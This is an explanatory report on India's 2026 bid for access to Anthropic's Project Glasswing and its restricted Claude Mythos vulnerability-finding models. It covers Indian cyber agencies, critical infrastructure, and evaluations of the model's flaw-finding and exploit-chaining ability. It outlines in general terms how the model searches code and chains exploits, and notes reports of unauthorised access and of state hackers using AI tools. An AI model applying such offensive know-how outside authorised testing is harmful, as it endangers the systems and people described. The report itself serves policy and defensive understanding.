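# India's request for US access to Anthropic's Project Glasswing

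## Project Glasswing and India's cyber defence agencies

In July 2026 India was negotiating with the United States for access to Project Glasswing, a programme through which the American AI company Anthropic supplies selected organisations with AI models that find security flaws in software. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), disclosed the talks on 3 July. The news agency IANS reported that he wanted to use the access to test the country's critical digital infrastructure.

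### Basic security terms

A **vulnerability** is a flaw that an attacker could use to break into software, disrupt it or steal data. For example, a water company's website might show a logged-in customer the bill for account 1001, with that number in the browser's address bar. If the programmer forgot to make the site check who owns an account, the customer could change 1001 to 1002 and see a neighbour's name, address and bill. A vulnerability that the software's developers do not yet know about is a **zero-day**, and no fix for it exists.

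An **exploit** is a way to take advantage of a flaw. Here, a few lines of code could request every account number in turn and save the replies. Most flaws are much harder to exploit, and some never lead to a working attack.

The developer fixes the flaw by adding one line that compares the account's owner with the person logged in. This fix is called a **patch**. If forty water companies bought the same software, each has to install the patch. In the meantime, an attacker can study it, work out what was wrong and attack the companies that haven't installed it yet.

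Suppose the developer receives sixty reports of flaws in a week. Someone has to reproduce each one, discard those that describe nothing real, and put the bill-reading flaw ahead of one that only garbles a page. This work is called **triage**, and AI has added to it. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted Daniel Stenberg of the open-source project curl as saying that he was spending hours a day on security reports, many of them very good.

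Finally, the water company may hire people to attack its website and report how far they got, which is called a **penetration test**. The testers look for the same flaws as a criminal would and may write the same exploit, but they have the company's permission. A tool that is good at this work is therefore also good at breaking in illegally, and Anthropic built its programme around that problem.

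### Glasswing at its launch

*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement of 7 April, lists twelve organisations, none of them a government. They are Anthropic itself; the software and cloud companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the device maker Apple; the chip and network suppliers NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco; the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but the announcement does not name them.

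Most of these organisations make software that others depend on. If Microsoft or the Linux developers fix a flaw, users in India and elsewhere benefit once they install the patch. But companies such as Apple and Cisco have no reason or right to scan code that Indian institutions wrote for themselves, so those institutions gain little protection for that code unless they, or someone working for them, can use the model.

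The model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. Launch partners could use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own foundational systems, and the additional organisations could scan open-source code as well as their own. Anthropic expected four sorts of task:

- local vulnerability detection, which means searching code for flaws;
- black box testing of binaries, or probing a finished program without seeing its source code;
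- securing endpoints, such as the laptops and phones attached to a network;
- penetration testing.

Anthropic presented these as what it anticipated, so they are better read as a description of defensive work than as a complete list of what was allowed. Partners were to share what they learned as far as they could, and the company promised a public report within 90 days, or by early July.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to cover the trial period and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. After the trial, participants would pay $25 for each million tokens the model read and $125 for each million it wrote. Tokens are the fragments of words or code that a language model handles. A scan in which the model read 10 million tokens of code and wrote 1 million tokens of analysis would cost $375. Money was hardly the obstacle for India, since a state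 could afford many such scans. PIB's *CERT-In* (2026), an explainer from the government's Press Information Bureau, reports that India set aside 7.82 billion rupees for cyber security in its 2025–26 budget.

Participants accessed the model through Anthropic's interface or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They did not receive a copy of it, so a supplier could cut off their access.

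Anthropic said it held back Claude Mythos Preview because the model could outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and had already found thousands of serious ones. Many flaws survive for years because few people have the expertise to find them, and a model that supplies that expertise cheaply removes this protection. Anthropic also expected other developers, some of them perhaps less careful, to reach the same level soon, so it wanted to give defenders a head start. It did not yet have safeguards that could reliably detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and planned to try new ones first on a forthcoming Claude Opus model that posed less risk. It eventually aimed to offer models of this class widely, though not Claude Mythos Preview itself.

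Concern about the model predated the launch. Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* that a draft blog post, made public by mistake in March, described the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities. Shares in several security companies fell by 5 to 11 per cent on the news. In 2025, Anthropic had disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's earlier tools to attack roughly 30 targets around the world, with AI agents doing most of the tactical work.

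Willison thought Anthropic's caution was justified, though he pointed out on the day of the launch that a company also gets a great deal of publicity by calling its own product too dangerous to release. He had traced one of the reported flaws, in the operating system OpenBSD, to code that was 27 years old, and people who maintain open-source software were giving similar accounts of AI-generated bug reports. Those maintainers were describing AI models in general, so their accounts are better evidence that the danger was real than that this model differed from others.

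Anthropic had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials, and it argued in the announcement that "the US and its allies" had to keep a decisive lead in AI. It offered its help to local, state and federal representatives, and named no foreign government as a partner. India is a US partner but not a treaty ally, so it was unclear from this wording where India stood.

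### The programme and the models

Project Glasswing is an arrangement about who may use certain Anthropic models and for what purpose. News reports often treat it and Mythos as the same thing, and a July IANS story called Glasswing an "advanced AI model". Anthropic distinguishes the initiative from the model on its product page, *Claude Project Glasswing*. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model in the initiative. A restricted successor, Claude Mythos 5, followed in June 2026, together with Claude Fable 5, a public version of the same underlying model with safeguards that block or redirect risky requests.

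Membership of Glasswing is separate from access to a model. The US order of June 2026 applied to models, so an organisation could in principle belong to the programme without having a model to use. From October, security teams outside Glasswing could also apply to Anthropic for access to a Mythos model. An official or newspaper that says India has "got Glasswing" may therefore mean an invitation, a working account, or both.

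### Who does what in India

Several Indian bodies share the work of cyber defence, and for years it was unclear which was responsible for what. *Mapping India's Cybersecurity Administration in 2025* (Bharadwaj, 2025) describes disputes between ministries under the old rules for dividing government work, including a reported attempt by the Home Ministry to claim the country's incident-response agency. In September 2024 the government amended the rules to make MeitY responsible for cyber security, the Home Ministry for cyber crime, and the Department of Telecommunications for the security of telecom networks. The National Security Council Secretariat, which sits under the Prime Minister's Office, coordinates them all.

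**MeitY** makes policy and regulations, trains officials and supports other agencies. It also houses the National Informatics Centre, which maintains government websites and data centres. These responsibilities led to its interest in the talks with the US.

**CERT-In**, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team, handles cyber incidents under MeitY. Since 2022, organisations have had to report incidents to it within six hours of detecting them. It also issues alerts, runs drills and approves the organisations that audit government and critical systems, 231 of them in 2025. CERT-In handled 2.94 million incidents that year, according to PIB, compared with the 1.5 million that Bharadwaj gave for 2023. Banking and healthcare accounted for 604,588 of the incidents in 2025 and another 367,462 in the first half of 2026, according to CERT-In data that the magazine Outlook Money reported from Parliament.

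These totals reflect CERT-In's workload more than the danger, since they do not show how many incidents were serious. According to PIB, CERT-In also identified and published 29 entries for the international catalogue of known vulnerabilities in 2025, while Anthropic counted thousands of finds by its model after a few weeks. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because CERT-In exists mainly to respond to incidents and a published entry has passed checks that a raw find has not. Still, the gap helps explain why such an agency would want the model.

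**NCIIPC**, the National Critical Information Infrastructure Protection Centre, oversees the protection of systems whose loss would most harm the country. It is part of the National Technical Research Organisation, a technical intelligence agency that reports to the national security adviser, not to MeitY. NCIIPC identifies critical systems for the government's approval, advises their operators on weaknesses and exchanges information on attacks and vulnerabilities with CERT-In. When a threat arises, it can demand information from operators and give them directions, but operators have the basic responsibility for protecting their own systems.

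That last rule limits what access to an AI model could achieve. Even if MeitY obtained the model and CERT-In ran it, the operator of a critical payment system, or the operator's supplier, would still have to write and install the patch for a flaw in that system.

**I4C**, the Indian Cybercrime Coordination Centre, is part of the Ministry of Home Affairs and helps police forces work together across state boundaries. It runs the national portal where victims report online crime, which had received more than 3.1 million complaints by the time Bharadwaj wrote, and it blocks SIM cards and websites that fraudsters use. It also gathers evidence and supports investigators, whereas CERT-In has no powers of investigation or enforcement. I4C and the police handle cases such as a caller tricking a pensioner into sending money. CERT-In also has a role when a thief steals money through a flaw in a bank's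 software, which is the kind of problem Glasswing addresses.

### What counts as critical

"Critical digital infrastructure", the phrase in reports of Krishnan's remarks, is looser than the terms in Indian law. The Information Technology Act defines *critical information infrastructure* as computer resources whose loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, public health or safety. The government can also issue a notice in the official gazette declaring a computer resource that affects such infrastructure a *protected system*. India's shared identity and payment platforms are usually called "digital public infrastructure", but no statute defines that term, as Rajkotwala and Jadhav (2026) complained in *Before India Exports Digital Public Infrastructure, It Should Define It at Home*. In practice, the authorities still treat these platforms as critical. Narayanan,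 Gupta and Sakarya (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, group them with power, banking, telecommunications, transport, and government and defence systems.

Officials and operators can use NCIIPC's *Guidelines for Identification of Critical Information Infrastructure* (2019) to decide what is critical. The criteria are the number and value of daily transactions, the number of customers, how soon an outage would cause harm, how wide an area it would affect, and which other sectors would fail as a result. Aadhaar and the Unified Payments Interface score high on nearly all of these.

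The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) maintains Aadhaar, the national identity system. An authorised bank or welfare office sends UIDAI a person's number together with a fingerprint, an iris or face scan, a one-time code or personal details, and UIDAI checks them against its database. MeitY's *Aadhaar is the world's largest biometric identity system* (2026) reports that Aadhaar had about 1.34 billion live holders in March 2026 and had completed more than 170 billion authentications. Krishnan's *The 11 year legacy of digital India* (2026) gives a larger figure of more than 1.44 billion because it counts all identities ever generated, including those no longer live.

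Authentication traffic is growing quickly. UIDAI handled 2.31 billion authentications in November 2025, or about 77 million a day, according to MeitY's *UIDAI records 231 crore Aadhaar authentication transactions in November* (2025). By September 2026, its chairman put the figure at about 100 million a day and said UIDAI was preparing for 250 to 300 million, according to IANS's *UIDAI prepares Aadhaar infrastructure for 300 million daily authentications* (2026).

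More than 3,100 benefit schemes and over 360 public services rely on these checks, according to MeitY's *UIDAI enabling multi-modal authentication, facilitating periodic updation of details* (2026). Officials may not lawfully deny an eligible person a benefit because authentication fails. They must accept other means of identification instead, though doing that for millions of people at once would be slow. The central database is a protected system, and NCIIPC continues to advise UIDAI on its security, as the government told the upper house of Parliament, the Rajya Sabha (2024). In March 2026, a month before Glasswing, UIDAI also launched a bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders who report vulnerabilities.

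The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) runs the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which moves money between bank accounts instantly. In June 2022 MeitY (2022) declared the computers behind UPI a protected system, along with those of two related NPCI networks, the Immediate Payment Service and the National Financial Switch. Under that notice, NPCI decides which staff, suppliers, auditors and officials may access them. An outside team would need NPCI's authorisation to test the live systems, with or without an AI model.

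UPI carried 24.72 billion payments worth 31.13 trillion rupees in November 2026, or about 824 million payments a day, according to NPCI data in IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it accounted for 86.7 per cent of India's payment transactions by number but only 9.6 per cent by value, and the average payment was 1,297 rupees, according to central bank figures in IANS's *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment transaction volumes* (2026). A separate system for large transfers carried 68.3 per cent of the value. If UPI failed, most payments by value would still go through, but shopkeepers and their customers would need cash.

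## What Mythos found in its first months, April to June 2026

UIDAI's bug bounty and CERT-In's approved auditors both depend on people with rare skills, and Claude Mythos Preview seemed able to do much of their work for the cost of computing time. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked the model to look for a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. The researchers also used it on finished programs whose source code they did not have, so a government could, in principle, check software it had bought as well as software it had written.

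Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that it expected many other developers to have models comparable to Mythos within 6 to 12 months. This made access more urgent for India, because attackers with such a model could search Indian systems for vulnerabilities whether or not India's defenders had one.

### How the model looks for flaws

Carlini and colleagues put a copy of a program and its source code in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet connection, so that nothing the model tried could reach a live system. They then gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph telling it to find a security vulnerability.

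A large program can have thousands of files, so the model first rated each one from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain a flaw. A file that only lists fixed values would get a 1, and one that handles data from the internet or checks users' identities might get a 5. The researchers then set separate copies of the model to work on different files so that they would not all report the same flaw. They started with the files rated highest.

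Each copy of the model read the code and identified a possible flaw, such as the program using a number supplied by an outsider without checking it. It then ran the program in the sandbox to test whether the flaw existed, and went back to reading if it didn't. At the end it reported either no flaw or a flaw with steps to reproduce it. Another copy checked whether the reported flaw was real and important, which filtered out flaws that would affect almost nobody.

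Some flaws are much easier to confirm than others. When a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't, a checking tool called a sanitizer stops it and records the error, which leaves little doubt that the flaw is real. A sanitizer would not detect the bill-reading flaw at the water company, because the website runs normally while it shows a customer the wrong bill. The researchers acknowledged that they could not validate logic flaws like this one with the same near-certainty, and most of the flaws they described in detail were memory errors. The websites and payment services that Indian institutions build for themselves probably have plenty of logic flaws, so Anthropic's best evidence does not apply directly to those systems.

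People do most of the remaining work. Security firms hired by Anthropic reproduce a finding, reassess how severe it is, check whether a fix already exists, and write a report for the software's maintainers, who design and release a patch. By convention, the finder keeps the details private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch comes out if that happens sooner. This gives users time to install the patch.

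### Three published examples

When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, more than 99 per cent of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so the company could describe only a few. It highlighted three, all of which it said had been patched. We can't judge the average finding from these showpieces.

The oldest flaw Mythos found was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used in firewalls. Anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine could crash it. The bug was in the code that acknowledges data received over a network, and it depended on two errors that each looked harmless. The program didn't check one end of a range of numbers, and an extreme value there could make two later comparisons contradict each other. Reviewers had missed the combination for decades, so finding it is good evidence that Mythos can follow a chain of reasoning through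 old, carefully inspected code.

Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20,000 running Mythos on OpenBSD about a thousand times, which produced several dozen findings besides this flaw. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

The second example was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the flaw. Many such tools are fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs and wait for it to crash. Random inputs were very unlikely to trigger this crash because it required a video frame split into tens of thousands of pieces, and a normal frame has a handful. A model that reads the code can detect that the numbering of the pieces will eventually reach a value reserved for something else. The researchers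 did not consider the flaw critical and thought it would be hard to exploit, so the five million runs are better evidence of the limits of fuzzing than of the danger to FFmpeg's users.

In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to gain complete control of a machine from an ordinary user account. A single flaw usually allows only one forbidden action, such as reading protected memory, and Linux's other defences make that action useless by itself. The researchers had nearly a dozen examples of the model linking two, three or four flaws to get past those defences. A team that ranks each flaw separately might postpone fixing minor ones that an attacker could combine.

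However, these attacks all started from an account on the machine. The model also found Linux flaws that an attacker could reach over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them.

### The CyberGym scores

Anthropic supported these examples with a score on CyberGym, a test that Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built from 1,507 past vulnerabilities in 188 software projects. The model receives a project's code from before the fix and a short description of the flaw. It must write an input that crashes the old version but not the patched one. The main score therefore measures whether a model can reproduce a known flaw, which is useful in triage, but not whether it would have noticed the flaw unprompted. The test also covers only memory errors in programs written in C and C++.

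In 2025 the best result in the paper was 22 per cent, by OpenAI's GPT-5. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gave Claude Mythos Preview 83 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's next-best model. That 16-point lead shrank when Anthropic's system card for the later Claude Opus 4.7 revised Claude Opus 4.6's score to 74 per cent, according to Epoch AI's 11 June review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

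Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also found that about 5 per cent of the descriptions were too vague to identify the right flaw, and thought the test could measure almost no further progress. A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), appeared in June with 920 flaws from 139 projects. Models have to find each flaw, prove that it exists and write the patch, which is much closer to what a national cyber agency needs.

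### What outside testers found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of Claude Mythos Preview in April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 per cent of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control, and estimated that this would take a human expert 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

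The model failed a second simulation, of an industrial site. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, which AISI tested in May, completed the company network simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial site simulation in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in the meantime, completed the company network simulation in 3 of 10.

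These simulations were easier than a real attack. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended organisations on its own, but would not say whether it could break into well-defended ones. That is still troubling for India, which has many small banks, hospitals and local government offices.

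Epoch AI combined the scores from about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. On the combined score, Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Its advantage in finding flaws was harder to establish. Across 21 large organisations, the number of newly published high- and critical-severity flaws was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic's partners had free credits for extra searching, and an older model might also have found far more flaws than usual with that much searching.

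This matters for India's case because defenders mostly need to find, check and fix flaws. Writing exploits also helps them, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Epoch AI thought the model's main practical advantages for defenders were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were urgent.

Newer models have since surpassed all these results. Claude Mythos 5, released on 9 June 2026, completed 36.7 per cent of the tasks in CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage attacks, compared with 29.2 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview and 16.6 per cent for the public model Claude Opus 4.8. By October Anthropic was offering Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved security teams.

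### Cheaper models and the curl scan

If public models could find most of the same flaws, India had much less reason to wait for Washington. The best-known evidence came from AISLE, a company that sells a competing AI security system. In April its researcher Stanislav Fort gave small, cheap models the code containing some of Anthropic's showcase flaws, a test he described in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. All eight models, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens, recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Only one worked out the whole chain of errors behind the OpenBSD flaw, and another labelled the code secure.

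*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the sceptics' arguments, objects that these models had been told where to look. Finding the right twenty lines in a large program is much of the work. Fort acknowledged that he had not tested a complete search, but argued that a well-designed system could narrow the search before passing it to a cheap model.

A reader then asked whether the small models could detect that a flaw had been fixed. Fort tested six of them on the patched FreeBSD code, three times each, and only one was correct every time. Three reported a vulnerability in every run. An agency that relied on those three models alone would waste time investigating flaws that had already been fixed.

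AISLE got a more convincing result from a real search, when it ran its own system on FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished scanning it and found three more vulnerabilities. So Anthropic's scan had not been exhaustive, and a restricted model was not the only way to find new flaws in well-examined code.

Mythos found only one real vulnerability in curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations. Anthropic had offered Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, access to the model through the Linux Foundation, but he never received it, and someone else ran the scan for him. He received the report on 6 May. As he recounted in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), the model examined 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team decided that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability of low severity. Other AI tools had already led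 to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing.

curl is an unusual case, though, because so many tools and people had already searched it. Stenberg himself expected that any project that had never had an AI scan would turn out to have a huge number of flaws, and that Mythos and many other models would find them. Much of the software in Indian ministries and public companies is probably in that position.

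The security writer Bruce Schneier went further than either of them in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), writing on 8 June that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also complained that Anthropic would not release the details behind its numbers. That complaint was fair, but he presented no test to support his claim about Mythos.

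*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox over two weeks earlier in 2026. Mozilla, which makes the browser, then found and fixed 271 while testing Claude Mythos Preview. That is a large increase for a browser that specialists inspect constantly, though the change of model may not account for all of it, because the two searches may have differed in length and cost.

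I doubt all this shows that India needed Mythos before it could start. Carlini and colleagues advised defenders to begin with public models, since Claude Opus 4.6 had found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked. India began its own tests of other models in July.

### The count of 10,000 flaws

On 22 May Anthropic announced that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. The partners had found them in their own software, mostly during the first month, and Anthropic added up the results. It did not say how many had been confirmed or patched, though news reports often repeated the number as Anthropic's own tally of confirmed flaws. Only a few partners gave their own figures, including the internet company Cloudflare, which had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical.

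Anthropic published much more about a separate scan of over 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. By 22 May, reviewers, mostly at six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6 per cent) were real and confirmed 1,094 (62.4 per cent) as high or critical. Maintainers had received reports of 530 high or critical flaws and had patched 75.

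The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, mistakenly described the open-source reports as part of the 10,000, which made it look as if the partners had patched less than 1 per cent of their flaws. Nobody outside the programme could calculate the partners' actual patch rate.

The open-source figures for all severity levels show how slowly the work went. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the May figures for reports and patches, and Anthropic (2026) updated them on 2 November.

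| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The November column includes flaws found by other Claude models. It also includes 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent to maintainers without an independent check, so some of those may be false alarms. "Patched" means the maintainers had released a fix, but many users may not have installed it.

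The model's severity ratings may also be too high. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89 per cent of 198 cases. About five months into the programme, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck compared the model's ratings with those of the maintainers, who know how people use their software. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that the model had rated 91.5 per cent of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers had rated only 51.3 per cent that way. If that pattern held for the partners, the 10,000 would shrink considerably but would still be a very large number for one month.

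### Why checking and patching became the bottleneck

A model can search a thousand files at once, but a person still has to check whether each finding is real, and another has to fix the code without breaking something else. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of the open-source flaws, but only 1,862 of the reports sent to maintainers had gone through that review. Anthropic said that it and the firms lacked the capacity to report many flaws they knew to be real.

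The maintainers were also struggling. High- and critical-severity flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. In late May, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025. Stenberg was working longer hours than ever and worried about his colleagues' health.

Companies that repair their own code can move faster because they do not have to write to a volunteer and wait. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that Anthropic sells to businesses, used the public model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Many Glasswing partners also had Claude Mythos Preview write patches, although someone still had to test them.

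Suppose CERT-In scanned several government systems and received 1,000 findings rated high or critical. At the rates from May, about 906 would be real and 624 would be correctly rated, but the agency would not know which ones. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that an expert needs around five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report. Checking the whole list would then take 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of work for one person. The model's demonstrations of the flaws would shorten this, perhaps by a lot.

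CERT-In would then have to find each system's owner and persuade them, or a supplier, to write a patch. Until they did, it would have to guard a list of ways to break into Indian government systems. It would probably do better to scan one important system at a time, no faster than the people responsible for repairs could keep up.

Even after a patch is released, defenders must install it before attackers exploit the flaw it fixes. Carlini and colleagues gave the model a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. It chose 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those 40. One of the harder exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. An Indian bank that installs patches once a month could be exposed for weeks to an attacker with a similar model, even if CERT-In had found the flaw quickly.

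## India is left out, then included, April to early June 2026

Indian companies began asking for access to Claude Mythos Preview within ten days of its launch. On 17 April, Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) named One97 Communications, which owns the payment app Paytm, and the payment companies Razorpay and Pine Labs. The three wanted to check their own systems for vulnerabilities. One97's chief executive, Vijay Shekhar Sharma, feared that intruders could enter a country's financial systems "from any node anywhere", according to an article republished by Esrot.

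NPCI, which runs UPI, was also seeking access. Reuters' *India's central bank in talks with global regulators* (2026) reported on 22 April that NPCI and a few banks wanted the model before any wider release so they could find zero-days first.

cioNetworks' *India Engages US and Anthropic Over Mythos AI Access* (2026) reported a belief that the first group of partners included no Indian company. This was uncertain because Anthropic had named only 12 of the organisations. Most other countries also had no known access. According to the Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries*, the UK's AISI was the only known group outside the US with access until shortly before June. India's apparent exclusion therefore isn't evidence that Anthropic or Washington had singled it out.

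### Sitharaman's warning and the instructions to banks

In late April the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, and the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called banks to a meeting. The public broadcaster News On AIR's *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman, IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chair meeting* (2026) reports that Sitharaman described the threat from the latest AI model as unprecedented. She asked the Indian Banks' Association to set up a coordinated response to attacks. According to Outlook Business, the chairman of the State Bank of India would lead this effort. She also told banks to hire the best security specialists they could find and to report anything suspicious to CERT-In immediately.

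She also wanted banks, CERT-In and other agencies to share information about threats in real time. Under CERT-In's existing rule, a bank could wait six hours after noticing an incident to report it. If the attacker was exploiting a flaw in software that twenty other banks used, several of them might be attacked in that time. Faster sharing would help against such an attack whether or not India had Mythos, though it would not find the flaw beforehand.

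The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, had reached a similar view of the danger. According to Reuters, its preliminary assessment was that Mythos could speed up both the discovery and the exploitation of vulnerabilities, and its officials had consulted the US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England. Unauthorised users had also reportedly gained brief access to the model through private online forums. If so, Indian banks might face attacks using Mythos before rival developers built comparable models.

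On 25 April Sitharaman went further, telling an awards ceremony that the new threat was "as big as a threat of war", according to TelecomLive's *Threat from Anthropic’s Mythos ‘as big as war’*. Her claim went well beyond AISI's results, which had not shown that the model could break into well-defended organisations.

Some figures in the Indian press were also questionable. Outlook Business' *Why India Is Seeking Access to Anthropic’s Mythos Despite Security Concerns* reported that Mythos could identify tens of thousands of vulnerabilities, compared with about 500 for Claude Opus 4.6, and called this a nearly 20-fold jump, although even 20,000 would be a 40-fold jump.

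The government also told CERT-In, NCIIPC and the financial sector to move quickly to protect power grids, telecom networks and banking channels. It was considering a broader policy for similar models from other companies, which was sensible because Anthropic expected such models soon.

### Talks with Washington and with Anthropic

Sitharaman said MeitY was in contact with the US government, Anthropic and companies already testing the model. *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access* (Kumar, 2026) describes two sets of talks, one between the governments and the other at Anthropic's American headquarters. MeitY had also brought in India's foreign ministry, according to *FM Sitharaman assesses Mythos risk on banking sector* (Vision IAS, 2026), a summary of an Indian Express report.

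At a conference in Chennai on 28 April, Krishnan confirmed the contact with Anthropic. He called the combination of AI and cyber security a "very real threat", according to Ease My Prep's *Govt in Talks with Anthropic Over AI Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026).

India needed both sets of talks because Anthropic chose the members of Glasswing but consulted US officials about the model. The launch announcement had left India's position unclear, but TelecomLive's *Before Mythos goes public, Indian IT also wants access* reported that Anthropic was discussing the security of critical infrastructure with the US and "allied democracies, including India". That description came from the newspaper and its unnamed sources, and Anthropic had not committed itself to it.

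### The argument for "equitable" access

Indian officials said they wanted equitable access, by which they seem to have meant two things. They wanted India to have the same access as American organisations, so that its critical infrastructure would not be at a disadvantage. They also did not want to favour particular Indian companies, according to Vision IAS's *India Seeks Fair Mythos Access* (2026), which summarises an Economic Times report.

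The argument for treating countries equally starts with the fact that Indian and American institutions run much of the same software. Suppose a bank in New York and a bank in Mumbai both use an open-source program to handle customer logins. The New York bank, which is in Glasswing, finds a serious flaw and switches off the affected feature the same day. The Mumbai bank may not learn of the flaw until the maintainers release a patch or the 90-day disclosure period ends.

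By June, the coaching company Vajiram & Ravi was relaying reports that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos to get into networks in countries such as China and Iran. If those reports were accurate, a foreign intelligence service could already search for flaws in software that India also runs, without intending to disclose them.

Nasscom, which represents India's technology companies, asked Anthropic to include Indian firms. It argued that businesses around the world depend on software that Indian companies write or maintain, so giving those companies the model would also make their foreign customers safer. The Mainstream's *India seeks early access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI to strengthen cyber defence* also reported the request.

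Nasscom's argument is the stronger of the two, because no American partner was going to patch Infosys's banking software. Nasscom's members also had a commercial interest. Infosys's chief executive, Salil Parekh, told analysts in April that Mythos could bring the company new work helping clients deal with vulnerabilities.

The main argument against wider access was security. Each new participant added a risk that an account or a list of unpatched flaws could leak, and Anthropic was already dealing with reports of unauthorised use. This is a good reason to choose few organisations and check them carefully, but a much weaker reason to choose none from a country of 1.4 billion people.

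The second meaning of "equitable" created a problem for the government, because obtaining the model for one bank or software company would give it an advantage over its competitors. Officials eventually said that the central government would not represent private companies in the talks and would focus on national concerns and critical infrastructure, according to MyInd's *India secures early access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* (2026). Companies such as Infosys therefore had to rely on Nasscom and their own contacts with Anthropic.

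### Where the model would run

Indian payment companies would have had trouble using Mythos even with Anthropic's agreement. A source told Reuters that Anthropic ran the model on strictly controlled servers in the US, where it could be difficult to test Indian data. Since 2018 the Reserve Bank has required payment companies to store complete transaction data, including users' information and payment messages, only on servers in India. The bank intended to apply its rules on keeping data in the country to any AI analysis of Indian customers' data.

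The rule would probably still let a company send a payment app's source code abroad for scanning, since the code need not contain anyone's transaction data. A penetration test of the live system could break the rule, because the model might read real transactions as it worked. The company could avoid this by testing a copy of the system with invented customers, although the copy might lack some of the original's flaws.

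But source code is sensitive too, especially when it controls an identity database. Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears* reported that by mid-May the government was pressing for Anthropic's Claude models to run on servers in India. The government was also discussing with the US how India might join Glasswing. Local hosting would keep Indian code and data in the country, but Anthropic would have to trust an Indian facility to secure a model it considered too dangerous to release.

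### The tests of late May

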